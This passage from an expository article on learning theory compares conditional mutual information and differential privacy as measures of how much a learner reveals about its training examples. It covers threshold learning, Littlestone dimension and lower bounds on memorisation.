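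With n = 1,000 and ξ = 0.1, the tracer wrongly accuses about one fresh example in 100,000. An ERM for thresholds that breaks ties by a fixed order has a CMI of at most 12.9 bits, so a tracer with this false accusation rate can identify, on average, at most about 13 of the ERM's 1,000 training examples.

A high CMI does not imply that a tracer can succeed. Attias and colleagues point out that a learner could spread the information over many examples, so the output reveals little about any one of them. Suppose the inputs are uniform and an algorithm computes a 40-digit binary fingerprint of each one. It adds the fingerprints of neighbouring examples digit by digit, without carrying, and publishes only these n − 1 sums. An observer with the supersample can try the four combinations for the first two pairs, keep the one that matches the first sum, and continue until all n coins are known, so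 the CMI is almost n bits. The sums look like coin tosses to a tracer with one candidate, whether or not that candidate was in the sample.

This is still poor protection. Anyone who knows, for example, which patient was first in the sample can subtract that patient's fingerprint from the first sum to get the second patient's, and then work out the rest.

### A low CMI can still expose someone

The rule that outputs the smallest input with label 1 reveals less than 2 bits about its sample, but in the blood-test example its output is one patient's exact reading. Anyone who knows that patient's reading to enough decimal places can confirm that the patient took part. The cut-off also shows that any patient with the disease and a lower reading did not take part.

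CMI stays low because the observer already has the reading, so seeing it in print reveals only the result of the coin flip that put it in the sample. The total also doesn't show how unevenly the leak is spread. With 1,000 patients, the average is less than 0.002 bits each, but the patient at the cut-off is fully exposed and almost nothing is revealed about most of the others. CMI is also an average over runs, so it can stay low for an algorithm that very occasionally publishes its entire sample.

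### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It requires that no single example has much influence on the output. An algorithm A is (α, β)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and every set W of outputs,

P[A(S) ∈ W] ≤ e^α · P[A(S′) ∈ W] + β.

The probabilities are over the algorithm's own randomness. Pure differential privacy means β = 0, and approximate differential privacy allows a small positive β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0, replacing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105.

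This guarantee holds for every patient and every sample, even against an attacker who knows all the other records, but it doesn't cover everything people mean by privacy. If a published cut-off is accurate, anyone who knows a patient's reading can guess the diagnosis. Differential privacy only ensures that the guess would have been about as good if that patient had stayed out of the study.

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that pure differential privacy bounds the distribution-free CMI:

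CMI(A) ≤ α²n/2 nats.

An α-differentially private algorithm has a CMI of at most α²n/2 nats. For α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 5 nats, or 7.2 bits. Substituting α²n/2 into the general CMI theorem shows that the expected gap between true and empirical error is at most α for any sample size.

The one-pair-at-a-time argument used for stable compression schemes shows why such a bound holds. An observer who knows every coin except the i-th is left with two possible training samples. These differ in one example, so each output is at most e^α times as likely under one as under the other. After seeing the output, the observer can assign a probability of at most e^α/(1 + e^α) to either side of the coin, which is 52.5% for α = 0.1. The output therefore gives the observer at most α²/8 nats of information about that coin. Adding up over the n pairs gives a CMI of at most α²n/8, a quarter of the bound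 above.

The converse fails for every deterministic algorithm whose output depends on the sample. If two samples give different outputs, then changing one into the other one example at a time must produce two neighbouring samples with different outputs. The output on the first of these neighbours has probability 1 there and 0 on the second, so the definition requires β ≥ 1, which makes the guarantee empty. This applies to the smallest-positive-example rule and all the ERMs with a fixed tie-breaking order, however low their CMI.

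Even a small β can allow a serious leak. An algorithm that publishes one training record, chosen at random, is (0, 1/n)-differentially private, because replacing a record changes the output only if the algorithm picks that record. Useful guarantees therefore need β to be far smaller than 1/n. The same algorithm has a CMI of at most 1 bit.

Pure differential privacy can also require much more data than low CMI. Bassily and colleagues compare the two for point functions, which are the classifiers that output 1 on a single input, together with the constant 0. As the domain grows, a proper learner with pure differential privacy needs more and more examples, but the ERM that picks at random and reveals at most 2 bits does not.

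### Thresholds cannot be learned privately on an infinite domain

A short argument shows why the domain matters for thresholds. On the domain {1, …, N}, each j below N defines a problem in which half of the examples are the input j with label 0 and half are j + 1 with label 1. The only threshold with a true error below 1/2 is t = j + 1. A proper learner that succeeds with probability 0.95 must therefore output this threshold with probability at least 0.95 on some sample from problem j.

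Replacing all n examples, one by one, turns that sample into any other. With pure differential privacy, each replacement lowers the probability of the output t = j + 1 by a factor of at most e^α. So on any one sample, each of the N − 1 possible answers has probability at least 0.95e^(−αn). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so

n ≥ ln(0.95(N − 1))/α.

For 64-bit numbers and α = 0.1, this is 444 examples, whereas 6 are enough without privacy. If the domain is infinite, no finite sample is enough.

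This argument fails for approximate differential privacy, because over n replacements the contributions from β grow to far exceed the tiny probabilities it relies on. Bassily and colleagues report that proper learners still need a sample of order log\* N, a result Mark Bun and others proved in 2015. log\* N is the number of times one must take the logarithm of N before the result is at most 1. It grows without limit, but so slowly that it is only 5 for N = 2⁶⁴, so the obstacle matters much more in theory than in practice.

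Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran extended the impossibility result to improper learners in 2019. They used Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in large enough structures, to show that on some large part of the domain any learner's behavior depends on the order of the inputs and hardly at all on their values. They then showed that a private learner of this kind fails.

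### The Littlestone dimension

The same four authors also showed that a class's Littlestone dimension determines whether it has this problem. The dimension is named after Nick Littlestone, who in 1988 studied learning from one example at a time. It is defined by a game between a learner and an adversary. In each round the adversary picks an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the correct one. Some member of the class must fit all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on every deterministic learner, or infinite if there is no limit.

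The Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension, since the adversary can go through a shattered set and contradict every prediction, but it can be much larger. For thresholds on the real line, the adversary starts with the input 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary announces 0, so the cut-off must be higher, and then asks about 0.75. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary announces 1 and asks about 0.25. The adversary can always find another input between the current bounds on the cut-off, so thresholds on the real line have infinite Littlestone dimension. Thresholds on {1, …, N} have Littlestone dimension about log₂ N. Point functions have Littlestone dimension 1, because a learner can predict 0 until its first mistake, which identifies the target.

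Alon and his co-authors proved that a class with infinite Littlestone dimension has no learner with approximate differential privacy, for constant α and sufficiently small β. A theorem of Shelah's from model theory shows that a class with a large Littlestone dimension contains a long series of thresholds, so the impossibility result for thresholds carries over. In 2020 Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse. For a class of finite Littlestone dimension, they built a learner that outputs a particular classifier with a fixed positive probability. Running the learner on many separate samples makes that classifier recur, so a private voting method can find it.

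A finite VC dimension guarantees that a class is learnable, but not that it is privately learnable. No algorithm, even a randomised or improper one, can privately learn thresholds on the real line. The ERM that encodes its sample in the digits of a threshold has a different problem, since another tie-breaking rule would avoid its leak.

### When every accurate learner exposes many examples

Without differential privacy, a learner for thresholds may expose only one or two patients. In some other problems, every accurate learner exposes many examples.

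Attias and colleagues proved a CMI lower bound for stochastic convex optimisation, the problem of minimising an average convex loss. The bound did not settle whether anyone could identify individual training examples, so they constructed an attacker that can. In one version of their problem, the data are vectors with k coordinates, each equal to 1/√k or −1/√k, and the learner must output a vector of length at most 1 that points roughly towards the distribution's unknown mean. The learner can find that direction only from the sample, so its output aligns better with training vectors than with fresh ones.

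When a learner comes within ε of the minimum loss using about as few examples as possible, the attacker identifies on the order of 1/ε² of them, which is a constant fraction of the sample up to logarithmic factors. The probability that it wrongly identifies any of n fresh examples as part of the sample can be made arbitrarily small. The result requires the number of coordinates, k, to be at least of order n² log n, which is about 7 million for 1,000 examples. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a guaranteed rate, both the necessary sample size and the number of exposed examples fall to order 1/ε.

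The accuracy target determines how many examples a learner must expose. A learner with 100 times as much data as it needs to reach that target can discard 99% of the data at random and expose none of the discarded examples.

Voitovych and colleagues identify the accuracy beyond which a learner must expose part of its sample. When distances are Euclidean, the best possible excess loss is of order 1/√n, and the best under differential privacy is of order 1/√n + √k/(αn), up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000, k = 1,000,000 and α = 1, these are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constants. For the hardest problems, any learner that beats the private rate by more than a logarithmic factor lets a tracer identify on the order of 1/ε² examples, where ε is the learner's excess loss. Near the best possible accuracy, that is a constant fraction of the sample.

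Similar results hold for other distances based on the sum of the p-th powers of the coordinates. For p above 2, the number of exposed examples is of order 1/ε^p, but the best private rate is still unknown.

### Counting bits instead of examples

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) describes a 2021 result by Gavin Brown and colleagues on how many bits of its data a learner must store. The inputs are strings of k binary digits and fall into many classes. Each class fixes roughly √k of the digits, and the rest are random. If the sample contains only one example of a class, the learner can't identify which digits are fixed, so it must keep on the order of k bits about that example, most of them irrelevant. For every accurate learner, the mutual information between its output and a sample of n examples is therefore of order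 nk bits, a constant fraction of all the data.

That result relies on classes with a single example. Feldman and colleagues ask how the required memorisation changes when the learner has n examples from one cluster and must tell new members from background points. They count only excess memorisation, the mutual information between output and sample given the cluster's true parameters. In their first problem, the clusters are normal distributions whose centres are just far enough from the background for one example to suffice. Every accurate learner then memorises at least order k/n bits.

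The proof compares the sample with a fresh point from the same cluster. They are only weakly related, so each bit of information about the sample gives at most about n/k bits about the fresh point. Accurate prediction requires a constant amount of information about the fresh point, and therefore at least order k/n bits about the sample. For n up to order √k, a simple learner nearly matches this bound by averaging the examples and keeping rounded values of only about k/n coordinates of the average.

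The rate depends on the problem. For the clusters of Brown and colleagues, the excess falls much faster than k/n, like k/4ⁿ, as long as n is at most a small multiple of log k. This is because a digit that varies between examples can't be one of the fixed ones, so each new example rules out half of the remaining irrelevant digits. With k = 1,000,000 and five examples, ignoring constants and logarithms, k/n is 200,000 bits and k/4ⁿ is about 1,000 bits.

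The CMI bounds measure something different, since CMI counts at most 1 bit per example however many of its digits the learner stores.

Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude from their compression method that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation, although the compressed learner may predict less well than the original. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026) concludes that whether memorisation can be avoided depends on its definition and on how one represents the output.

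The forced exposure in convex optimisation also requires at least as many dimensions as examples, up to a constant factor. By contrast, Voitovych and colleagues find that every binary classification problem with a fixed VC dimension d has a learner with optimal sample size that reveals few of its examples. A tracer with a very low false-positive rate can identify at most order d(log n)² of the learner's n training examples, a fraction that vanishes as n grows. For thresholds the limit is a constant, even though no differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds on the real line.
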